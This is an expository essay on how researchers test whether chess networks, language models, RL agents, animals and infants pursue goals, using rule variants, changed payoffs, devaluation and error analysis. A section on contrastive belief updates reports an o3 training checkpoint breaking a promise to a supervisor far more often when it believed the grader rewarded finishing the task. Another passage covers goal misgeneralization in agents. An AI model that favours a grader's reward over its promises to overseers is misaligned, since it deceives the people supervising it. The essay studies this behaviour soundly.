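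Mészáros and colleagues also ran a tournament in each form of chess between the network and five weakened versions of Stockfish. The network came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde, but its Lichess ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents rely on memorised openings and also lose that help in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games. If so, the type of opponent explains why the network's results in Chess960 fell in the tournament but not on Lichess.

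### Winning at Horde without knowing the aim

Stockfish cannot play Horde, in which White has no king. Mészáros and colleagues attribute this to its "being a goal-driven engine" that seeks checkmate, but it is also because Stockfish is programmed for games in which each side has a king. A network trained only to copy Stockfish's moves can play Horde and sometimes wins. Taking failure in a variant as a sign that a player has no goal would therefore rank the network as more goal-driven than Stockfish, even though Stockfish has the clearer goal.

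Mészáros and colleagues report that the network won 31 of its 250 games as White and 76 of its 250 as Black. The second number seems to be a mistake. In their results table, the network's opponents won 205 games as White and no games were drawn, which leaves the network 45 wins as Black. The 76 is probably its total for both colours, since 31 and 45 add up to 76. Of the 45 wins, 21 came against the weakest engine and only four against the two strongest.

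They consider it surprising that the network did better as Black, with a new objective, than as White, with the usual objective but 36 pawns. But Black has an advantage in Horde. Black won about 58% of all games in their tournament, and the weakest engine won 93 games as Black and 40 as White. The network's better record as Black therefore doesn't show that it had adapted to the new objective.

They also observe that, as Black, it favoured captures. The new objective requires captures, but capturing is also a good habit in standard chess and usually brings a player closer to checkmate, so all three explanations predict this preference. A better test would use positions in which the most natural capture lets a white pawn through to become a queen, while a quieter move keeps every pawn within reach.

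The latest version of *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* makes more cautious claims than the first. It describes the network's reasoning about rules as robust and its strategic reasoning as "more limited".

### Whose preference it is

One could reasonably object that this network does not want to win. It chose its moves because they matched Stockfish's, and Stockfish chose the moves in the training data because they led toward winning. If the labels had come from an engine that was trying to lose, the same training would have produced a network that preferred losing moves. On this view, the goal belongs to Stockfish, and the network is more like a recording of Stockfish's play.

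A preference can be a player's own even if it came from someone else. Stockfish got its aim from its programmers, and many people want to win at chess because a parent taught them to. A person who learns by copying a master may not understand the purpose of the moves at first, but later play to win. On Dennett's view, a player has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps to predict its behaviour, and the assumption that the network will usually play the winning move predicts its choices in new puzzles quite well.

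Under the definition of goal pursuit, a player's choices must also change when the way to reach the outcome changes, and the network's choices do change from one new position to the next. But the network can't respond to a change in the outcome itself, because its input describes only the board and can't indicate that the game is Horde. A strong human player shown a Horde position and asked for Black's best move, without being told the rules, would also have to guess what wins. The network's poor results in Horde therefore can't show whether it would have played for the new aim if its input had specified that aim.

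The network seems to have a stable preference for moves that win standard chess and to have copied this preference from an engine. Whether that preference is the network's own goal depends partly on how we define "goal". Answering the rest of the question would require a player that can be told what counts as winning.

### Asking a player to lose

A tester can show such a player each position twice under the same rules, once with an instruction to win and once with an instruction to lose. Only the aim changes, while the player's skill and its familiarity with the board stay the same.

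Suppose each position has three moves, one of which is best for winning. A player picks that move in 50 of 100 positions when told to win and in 20 when told to lose. In the noisy-choice model, its β for winning falls from 0.69 to −0.69. A player that only repeated familiar moves would pick the best move about 50 times under both instructions. The first player is weak, but its goal affects how it plays.

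This works well only if the result under the instruction to lose falls below chance. If it had fallen only to 33, the player might have stopped caring about the position and started picking moves at random. At 20, the player is avoiding the best move, which requires some idea of which move is best.

A tester who ignored the instructions and pooled the results would find that the player chose the best move 35% of the time, hardly more than chance, and might conclude that it had no preference. MacDermott and colleagues argue more generally that the goal-directedness of an agent that takes instructions can be fully seen only if the target includes the instruction. They also note that their measure gives a high score to a system that reliably achieves the worst outcome, because that is just as unlikely to happen by accident. A tester who wants avoiding a goal to count as negative can make the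 score negative when the system does worse than random.

### Changing the payoffs

Changing what the moves are worth also changes the aim. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) did this with two well-known games in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each secretly choose to cooperate or defect. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers kept the names of the moves and replaced the payoffs with those of another game, the Stag Hunt.

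| Your move | Other player's move | Your points, Prisoner's Dilemma | Your points, Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 4 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 6 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 2 |

In the Stag Hunt, a player does best by making the same move as the other player. Cooperating earns more points on average than defecting when the chance that the other player cooperates is above one third. The prompt listed the payoffs and included an instruction to maximise points. Each game lasted 16 rounds, so two players who always cooperated would each earn 64 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 96 in the Stag Hunt. Two who always defected would each earn 32 in either game.

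The table below gives average totals with the simplest prompt, first against a copy of the same model and then against "tit for tat", a program that repeats its opponent's last move.

| Model | Copy, Prisoner's Dilemma | Copy, Stag Hunt | Tit for tat, Prisoner's Dilemma | Tit for tat, Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 30.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 96.0 | 31.6 | 49.8 |
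| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 32.0 | 68.0 | 35.8 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 43.8 | 32.6 | 34.2 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 66.2 | 25.8 | 74.6 |

When Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama played copies of themselves, they cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same moves earn a perfect 96 points in the Stag Hunt. Their totals rose because the payoffs did, so the totals don't show that either model adapted. A program that always cooperated would have scored the same. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 68 points in the Stag Hunt, but its play is better evidence of responding to the payoffs, because the model had defected throughout the Prisoner's Dilemma and could not have reached that average without often cooperating. Mistral Large cooperated less with its copy when cooperation was worth more.

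Claude Sonnet 3.5 changed its moves against tit for tat. A total of 30.6 means that both players mostly defected, while a total of 59.2 requires a good deal of cooperation. The totals varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33.6, so the model probably settled on cooperation in some runs and on defection in others. Continued defection in the Stag Hunt may be a sign that a model relies too much on the familiar game, as Georgousis and colleagues believe, but a model that wants points and expects the other player to defect should also defect.

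Georgousis and colleagues changed Rock-Paper-Scissors so that when Paper beat Rock, the winner gained 3 points instead of 1 and the loser lost 3. In the ordinary game, the safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Many models stayed close to that after the change, which the researchers interpret as reliance on a memorised rule. An opponent who noticed this could always choose Paper and gain, on average, (3 + 0 − 1) / 3, or about 0.67 points per round, from a model that kept playing all three moves equally.

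The right response is harder to work out than it looks. Georgousis and colleagues look for a shift toward the moves with higher rewards, which suggests playing more Paper. But if both players are tempted to play Paper, Scissors becomes more attractive. The new safe strategy is to play Rock a fifth of the time, Paper a fifth and Scissors three fifths. Every move earns an average of zero against this strategy. Rock, for example, loses 3 points a fifth of the time and gains 1 point three fifths of the time. A tester who expected more Paper would mark this strategy as a failure to adapt. Most of the models also had little room for the calculation because their answers were limited to 50 tokens, so staying with equal proportions may reflect a lack of capability.

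The researchers also changed the names of the moves while keeping the payoffs, so that Rock beat Paper, for example. Apart from some initial confusion, this should not affect a player that chooses moves for their points. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 stayed fairly stable, while Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 became less consistent. If a player's choices follow the payoffs both in this test and in the earlier one, where the names stayed the same, recall is a poor explanation for them.

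### Food that an animal no longer wants

Psychologists have long used the same idea with animals. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it to get the food or out of habit, and the pressing looks the same either way. To find out which, an experimenter can make the food unattractive and see whether the rat still presses.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first such experiment with illness, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, some of the rats ate the pellets and got an injection that made them ill. Others got the same pellets and the same illness at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had come to associate the pellets with illness pressed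 it less.

The lever produced no pellets during this final test. If it had, a rat might have stopped pressing simply because it got a pellet, disliked it and learned that pressing now had a bad result. Without pellets, the rat had to combine what it already knew, that the lever brought pellets and that it no longer wanted them. Both groups had the same training with the lever, so a difference in skill cannot explain the result.

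A rat that keeps pressing is harder to interpret. In later experiments, Balleine and colleagues found that after a single pairing with illness, rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. Until then, they apparently had not learned that they disliked it. Rescorla, however, found an effect without the second taste. To explain the difference, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After the illness, the rats did less of the second action, which was closest to the reward, but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action too.

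If the experimenters had measured only the first action and skipped the second taste, they would have concluded that the rats were acting out of habit. But the same rats reduced both actions once these produced the sugar that had made them ill. Similarly, a player that keeps making its old moves after a rule change may have received the information that the old outcome is no longer worth anything, but that information may not yet be used by the part of its decision-making that picks the move.

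### Changing what a model believes

Another problem with telling a language model about a new aim is that the model may treat the instruction as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants to see. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid this by changing what the model believes before they test it. They wanted to know whether models do what their users and developers want or what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. A model that pursues high scores behaves the same way as one that pursues the developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

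The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies could not imitate the behaviour. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

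In early trials, describing only the grader's preference did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must approve of the law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences forces the model to choose between them.

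Comparing the two copies also removes the effect of habit, as the noisy-choice model shows. If the grader likes a particular style and the other party doesn't, the log-odds that a model uses that style are h + β(g − d), where h is its ordinary habit of using the style, g is the value it places on pleasing the grader, and d is the value it places on pleasing the other party. If the preferences are reversed, the log-odds are h − β(g − d). Subtracting the second from the first gives 2β(g − d), which doesn't depend on h. Højmark and colleagues report this difference in log-odds, and a positive value means that the model gives more weight to the grader's wishes.

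To check the method on comparison players, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified all three on short programming problems. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed only for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model had also leaned toward the grader, and training had moved it toward users. Without the original for comparison, a tester would have concluded that the training had no effect.

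Højmark and colleagues then studied versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
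|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The gap between the conditions grew from about 0.7 in log-odds for the early version to 4.2 for the later one. Whether the later version kept its promise depended mainly on what it believed the grader wanted. A test of honesty under only one belief would have missed this, because the later version looks far more honest than the early one under one belief and far less honest under the other.

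The size of the gap depends on the kind of task, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. They also do not distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else. Any move preference is likewise consistent with both kinds of goal. As long as the offer stands, a child who plays to win because her grandfather has promised her an ice cream will choose the same moves as one who just likes winning.

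An equivalent test for a chess-playing model would be to train one copy on documents saying that the winner of a variant is the first player to lose every piece, and another on documents saying that the winner is the first to capture every piece. Researchers would then give both copies the same positions and the variant's name, without mentioning how to win. If the copies' moves differed in the direction of the two aims, even weakly, neither the appearance of the board nor a shared habit could explain the difference.

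## Errors that point toward a goal

When an action succeeds, an observer can't tell whether the person wanted that result or just happened to bring it about. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of how dogs react to people, explains that a successful action's outcome matches its goal. Researchers who study how animals and children read intentions therefore often show them failed actions.

Failures can be as useful as successes for studying a player in a rule variant. A *goal-directed error* is a wrong move that makes sense as a step toward some identifiable outcome. Suppose two players each go wrong in 60 positions out of 100. If one keeps making captures that only just fail to reach the enemy king, while the other's mistakes have nothing in common, the first player's mistakes are much better evidence of a goal.

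### Reading an aim from a failed attempt

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether 18-month-old children can recognise what an adult is trying to do when the adult never succeeds. He used five specially built toys that no child could have seen before. One was a box with a button that set off a buzzer. The adult tried to press the button with a stick but missed to the left, then to the right, then too high. Another was a dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull, but the adult's hand kept slipping off the end. The adult showed no sign of disappointment. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

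| What the children saw | How often they did the intended action |
|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 76% |
| The adult trying and failing | 80% |
| The adult handling the toy in some other way | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

Each group had ten children. Those who had seen only failures did the intended action as often as those who had seen it done, and they were not significantly slower. They could have copied the failures instead, since nine of the ten children who saw the adult handle the toys in other ways copied at least one of those arbitrary actions.

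The adult's three misses with the stick landed in different places around the button, which suggests that the adult was trying to press it. An observer who recorded only whether the buzzer sounded would not have had this evidence.

In a second experiment, a machine with pincers pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off in the same way as a human hand. Only 10% of the children who watched the machine then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% of those who watched a person. The children seem to have relied partly on what kind of thing was moving, not just on how it moved. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that nobody can infer a goal from behaviour without some assumptions about the one behaving. Someone who watches a language model make near misses has to decide whether to treat it more like the person or more like the machine, and can't decide that from the near misses alone.

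The children were also wrong in a sense because, as Meltzoff notes, the adult was only pretending to try to pull the dumbbell apart. A language model trained on the games of people who were trying to win might likewise make mistakes that resemble theirs without sharing their goal.

According to *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism*, some researchers think the task may measure children's understanding of desires rather than intentions. The dispute matters little here, since either would involve seeing that the adult wanted something he didn't get.

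### The same failure, with and without the aim

A second group of experiments compares people who fail because they can't do something with people who fail because they don't want to. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a design in which a person repeatedly gave a chimpanzee food through a glass panel, but on some trials the food never arrived. In the unwilling versions, the person stared at the food, ate it, or teased the chimpanzee with it. The researchers matched each of these with two versions in which the person was unable to hand over the food, keeping the food's movement and the person's gaze direction as similar as they could. In one match for teasing, the person clumsily dropped the food on the way.

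In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) found that chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left earlier when a person was unwilling to give them food than when the person was unable to. The chimpanzees got no food in either case, and they had not been trained to respond differently. In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues ran a similar test in which a woman handed toys to babies. At 9, 12 and 18 months, the babies were more impatient when she was unwilling to give them the toy than when she was unable to. Six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the two apart.

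Neither the unwilling person nor the unable person delivers any food, although the unwilling person could and the unable person is trying to. Counting the food delivered therefore cannot distinguish them. Inferring that a player has no goal from a drop in its capability is like mistaking the unable person for the unwilling one.

The results for apes are mixed. *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, a study of macaques, describes an experiment in which chimpanzees and orangutans looked for food more often in a box that a person had marked on purpose than in one marked by accident. It also cites a similar experiment in which chimpanzees showed no such preference.

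### Four kinds of wrong move in one position

It is White's turn in the following atomic chess position. Columns run from a to h and rows from 1 to 8, starting from White's left-hand corner.

- **White:** king g1, queen c2, rooks d1 and e1, pawns b2, f2, g2 and h2
- **Black:** king g8, queen b7, knight c3, pawns e6, f7, g7 and h7

White can win at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, because the explosion reaches the black king. Under ordinary rules, the king would just take the queen. Black is threatening something similar, since the queen on b7 can take the pawn on g2 and explode the white king. Here are four legal moves that lose:

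| White's move | Under ordinary rules | Under atomic rules | What the error fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook d1 to d8 | Checkmate | Black ignores the check and explodes White's king | The old objective |
| Rook e1 takes the pawn on e6 | Offers a rook for a pawn | Destroys the rook and the pawn, but the black king is one square outside the blast | The new objective, with a miscalculation |
| Pawn b2 takes the knight on c3 | Wins a knight for nothing | Also blows up White's own queen | A familiar move |
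| Pawn h2 to h4 | Pointless | Pointless | None of these, on its own |

All four moves lose to the same reply, Black's capture on g2, so a measure such as centipawn loss or lost winning chances would rate them equally bad. But they give very different evidence about whether the player has a goal.

The capture on e6 is the best evidence that the player is trying to win the new game. A pawn defends that square, so a player following habits from ordinary chess would tend to avoid it. The move makes sense if the player hoped the explosion would reach the king and misjudged its size by one square, much as the adult's stick came down beside the button.

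The rook move to d8 would be excellent if only checkmate mattered, because no black piece can block the check or take the rook. White may have seen this and missed only that Black can now win by an explosion. But this back-row checkmate is one of the best-known patterns in chess, so a player relying on recall might choose the move too. A tester could separate the two explanations by using positions with checkmates that hardly ever occur in real games.

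Taking the knight fits recall better than the old objective, since a player who wanted checkmate and saw it would give checkmate. The player could also be trying to win under the new rules and have forgotten its own queen. The tester can check this by moving the queen out of the explosion's range. If the player then takes the knight more often, explosions influence its choice somewhat.

A single pawn move to h4 is very little evidence about a player's goal. Even across many positions, errors with no common direction don't support any particular goal. They don't rule one out either, because in the noisy-choice model, a player that cares about winning but can hardly tell good moves from bad ones also makes such errors.

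One wrong move cannot establish a pattern, and the tester needs to know how often each kind of error would occur by chance. Suppose a player chooses a wrong move in 40 positions, and in each position one in twenty of the available wrong moves is a near miss like the capture on e6. A player choosing wrong moves at random would make about two near misses. If the player makes 14, and strong players of ordinary chess would almost never choose those moves, then neither chance nor recall of ordinary chess explains the errors well.

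### Refuting a move and then playing it

Co and Konuganti built their test around the third kind of error. They took half of the positions from ordinary games on Lichess and half from atomic games, and kept only those in which the best ordinary move fails badly when captures cause explosions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did much worse on these positions under the changed rules.

In the study, a model would correctly work out in its written reasoning that a capture was bad under the atomic rule, then play it anyway. Co and Konuganti call this "unpropagated refutation" and distinguish it from not knowing the rule.

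Co and Konuganti have presented these results in several papers, which explain them somewhat differently. One treats the pattern as evidence of a memorised policy. *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* instead emphasises that the models can partly use the new rule but often fail to take it into account when choosing a move. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* similarly describes "local rule application that fails to control action selection".

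There is good evidence that habit plays a part. Co and Konuganti saw a gap in performance between the two sets of rules only when they selected positions in which the habit and the rule conflict, and not in an unfiltered comparison. But two other results are hard to explain if the models rely on recall alone. When the researchers removed the atomic rule from the prompt, performance collapsed, so the rule must have been influencing the models' moves. More reasoning also narrowed the gap, but didn't close it.

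The two explanations are compatible. Habit may lead the model to consider the capture, and the model doesn't reject it because it fails to use its calculation when choosing a move. People make similar mistakes. A driver may remark at breakfast that the bridge is closed and still take the road to it half an hour later, though the driver wants to get to work the whole time.

To tell whether habit or a weak link between reasoning and choice matters more, a tester could check whether the model plays unfamiliar moves that it has just shown to be bad. If it does, the link is weak in general. If it plays only familiar moves that it has shown to be bad, habit is overriding its reasoning.

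Unpropagated refutation, where a player says what a capture would destroy but makes the capture anyway, should still count somewhat against the claim that these models were trying to win. It is one of the cases that would support recall. How much it should count depends on how often a model's refutations stop it from making the capture. If a model refutes 100 captures and plays ten of them, someone who reads only the reasoning behind the blunders will find the ten refutations that had no effect and miss the 90 that worked.

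Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how a model chooses. Arghal and colleagues trained a program to predict GPT-OSS-20B's moves through a grid from its internal activity. The program predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had written any reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. The model hadn't necessarily chosen the move before writing, because information about the goal's rough location would also help predict it. But some of what shaped the choice was present before the model wrote anything. When a chess model writes that a capture is bad and then plays it, something not in the text may have decided the move.

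Stronger models have since replaced both models in the study. Because more reasoning narrowed the gap, the newer models may well show a smaller one, but this would have to be tested on the same kind of positions.

### The pull of a useless key

Arghal and colleagues also gave their model a task in which its errors could point toward a goal. In one set of grids, it had to pick up a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. They then removed the door but left the key. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, and the model could see the whole grid, so it could see that there was no door.

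The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went toward the key.

About 97% of the model's moves were optimal, so the 75% figure describes a small number of errors. It should also be compared with the rate for random moves. When a key lies diagonally from the model on an open grid, two of the four possible moves bring the model closer to it, so about half of random moves would go toward the key. The model does seem to be pulled toward the key, but less strongly than the 75% suggests.

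In another test, two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while a player with no preference would take each path about half the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%), but with 100 pairs of runs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction in the prompt. On that account the key, like the undefended knight on c3, is a familiar cue that prompts a move toward it. But the model might instead have had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys. These explanations predict different behaviour if a tester puts a wall in front of the key. A model with the goal of collecting keys should walk around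 the wall, at least sometimes, while one that merely drifts toward familiar objects should bump into the wall or stop heading for the key. The tester could also say in the prompt that picking up the key loses points, much as psychologists made sugar unattractive to rats.

An older experiment by Langosco and colleagues is a clearer case. They trained an agent in mazes where it earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

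The agent went out of its way to collect keys in mazes it had never seen. This took more than drifting toward a nearby object, because the route was different each time. "It wants keys" predicts the agent's behavior better than "it repeats familiar moves." The pictures in the corner also help show what it was after, apparently anything that looked like a key, whether or not it could open a chest.

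### Competent pursuit of the wrong objective

The keys example is a case of goal misgeneralization. Another is the agent that still ran to the end of the level after Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the coin experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The baseline was that high because the coin is often in the way. The paper suggests that this small difference may exist only because the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck.

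During training the coin lay next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall or simply to move right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept moving right through it. But the part of the agent that estimates how good a situation is gave the highest value to standing beside the wall, so different parts of the agent had learned different things. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both experiments resemble the chess positions in which the old objective, the new objective and recall predict different moves.

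The contrast with a loss of capability is clearest in an experiment that Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it learned to follow a partner that visited them correctly. The researchers changed the test in two ways:

- They flipped the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.
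- They replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it past the obstacles and kept losing points, even though it could see that it was losing them.

Shah and colleagues note that doing nothing or moving at random would usually earn 0 or 1 point, while following the bad partner led to a significantly negative total. The agent with the lower score was therefore the one clearly pursuing something. A tester who took a bigger drop as stronger evidence against a goal would rank these two cases in the wrong order.

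In a simple grid, Langosco and colleagues could tell such cases apart by comparing how likely the observed path was for an agent with some goal and for a "device" with none. They treated every square the agent could reach as a possible goal. A policy that headed for the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was only 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else, although it too had reached the goal perfectly in training. The result depends on the list of possible goals, and they acknowledge that a useful one is hard to write for anything much more complicated than a grid. In atomic chess, the list would need to include at least exploding the king, checkmate and winning material by the ordinary count.

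Shah and colleagues call an error goal misgeneralization only if the system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, for instance after a small change to its prompt. If a player moves its rook to d8 because it can't work out explosions at all, that would be a failure of capability by their definition, even though the move fits the old objective.

They also use "goal" broadly, so that a system can have one without desiring anything or representing the goal internally. They gave Gopher, a large language model from that period, ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers. In each, the model had to ask for the missing numbers before giving the answer. When they gave it a sum with nothing missing, 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. They describe this as pursuing a goal of asking at least one question. But every example had begun with a question, so recall explains the behavior equally well.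 This looks more like the pawn taking the knight on c3 than like the agent that followed a bad partner around obstacles.

### Systematic and variable error

Sorting errors by hand requires judgement about what each one was for. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something simpler, namely whether a model makes the same mistake each time it tries the same task. They gave each question to a model at least 30 times in most of their tests and split its error into two parts:

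error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of the error, which remains after averaging over all the attempts. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 when every attempt goes wrong in the same way and 1 when the errors are entirely inconsistent.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Variance also made up a larger share of the error in longer attempts at the same question, although these were about as accurate as shorter ones, so the pattern was not just due to harder questions taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the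 hardest questions their errors were as inconsistent or slightly more so.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't serve any stable goal. If that is right, there is less reason to see a hidden goal behind every failure. But a tester can't use their measure to determine whether a particular player has a goal.

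For example, suppose three players each face the atomic chess position ten times. We use a version of the measure based on squared error, where every wrong move counts as an error of 2 and the winning move as an error of 0.

| Player | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the knight ten times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes five different wrong moves, twice each | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
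| Wins five times and takes the knight five times | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third player makes the same mistake whenever it goes wrong, while the second player's mistakes are scattered. The third still gets a higher share of variance because the measure also counts the difference between its right and wrong answers. A tester who wants to know whether a player's errors have a common direction should look at the errors separately from the right answers.

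Variable errors are also compatible with a goal. Meltzoff's adult missed the button in three different directions, and the children still knew what he seemed to be trying to do. Similarly, a player that wanted to lose might give away its queen in one game and a rook in the next, so its moves would vary but it would keep losing. Hägele and colleagues found a related pattern when they trained small models to imitate a program that approaches the lowest point of a curved surface step by step. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

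Errors can be systematic without a goal behind them, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high. The first player in the table also errs systematically, but it may take the knight out of habit, to gain material, or because it has misread its queen's position. Separating systematic errors from random ones can still be a useful first step. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged, so a tester could ask for ten attempts at each position and keep the most frequent move. This would remove much of the random variation, and the remaining mistakes would be the ones worth sorting by the purpose they might have served.

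Even when an error is systematic, the tester has to change the conditions and see whether the error changes with them. Suppose the agent with the upside-down view had got stuck in the same place near the top of the map on every run. Its error would have been systematic, but few people would say that reaching that place was its goal. If it had found its way back there from new starting points and around new obstacles, they would have had a reason to say so.

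## Attempts to recover after a setback

The philosopher Ernest Nagel emphasised two signs of a goal, persistence and plasticity. An agent would show both if it kept returning to one place from new starting points and around new obstacles. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a homing torpedo. The noise of passing whales draws it off course, but it shows persistence by turning back toward the target ship once they have gone. It shows plasticity by reaching the ship whether it is launched from the south or the west.

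Nagel excluded the ball in a bowl because, unlike the torpedo, it has no internal parts that respond to one another to correct its course.

In a game, the disturbance is a setback, such as a reply that blocks the player's plan. A *recovery attempt* is a switch, after a setback, to a new plan that leads toward the same outcome.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea turned both ideas into numbers. They define persistence as

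P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that go toward the goal, and R is the share that would go toward it by chance. A score of 1 means that every move goes the right way, and 0 means that the moves are no better than chance. R matters because the surroundings can do some of the work. A bacterium at the edge of a dish will tend to move toward food in the middle whether or not the food attracts it, because the edge limits where it can go.

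This formula does not depend on winning. Suppose a beginner at atomic chess tries to attack the enemy king, and her opponent blocks the attack in each of 20 games. In 12 of them, her next move opens another way to reach the king. If a random legal move would do that a fifth of the time, her persistence is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. She might still lose 17 games because she keeps overlooking threats to her own king. If she wins the other three from quite different positions, once with the queen, once with a knight and once with a pawn, her play is also plastic in Nagel's sense.

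Lee and McShea measure plasticity more strictly. They plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, and define plasticity as 1/S, where S is the slope of the line. An agent that always goes straight to the goal scores 1, and one that takes two steps for every unit of distance scores 0.5. They chose this measure because even an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach a goal on a line or a flat surface, if nothing keeps it away. But inefficiency also lowers the score, so the measure partly reflects skill. They describe a person who always has the goal in mind but pursues it in tiny zigzags, nearly all of which bring him slightly closer, so he has high persistence but low plasticity.

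In one of Lee and McShea's experiments, a person tried to find a heat source under a metal plate by moving one finger across it, and scored 0.18 for plasticity over 40 runs. *E. coli* bacteria swimming toward a chemical that attracts them scored 0.50 or 0.71, depending on where the researchers placed the finish line. The bacteria's persistence was only about 0.04, because 52% of their movements went toward the chemical. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the person's scores with the bacteria's, since the tasks were so different, and they don't set a score above which something has a goal. For a weak player in a rule variant, persistence and plasticity in Nagel's sense are more useful than the stricter measure, under which slow progress would lower the player's score.

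### Rebuilding a fallen tower

Everitt and colleagues tested persistence in language models by asking them to stack 15 blocks into one tower. When the tower reached a preset height, the program reported that wind had knocked it down and that strong winds were making construction very difficult. It gave the model the choice to stop or start over. The researchers recorded the average height each model achieved.

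The OpenAI and Anthropic models ranked in the same order by their tendency to rebuild as by their goal-directedness on the main tasks, meaning how much of their skill they used there. This is some evidence that the two tests measure the same thing, but three of the eight models in the study, all Gemini models, did not fit the pattern.

In one run, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo lost its tower at a height of five blocks and stopped after nine of its 100 allowed steps, on the grounds that building a tower "may not be feasible" in such wind. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, wrote that it was determined to complete the task, and started again. The second tower stayed up, and the model placed all 15 blocks.

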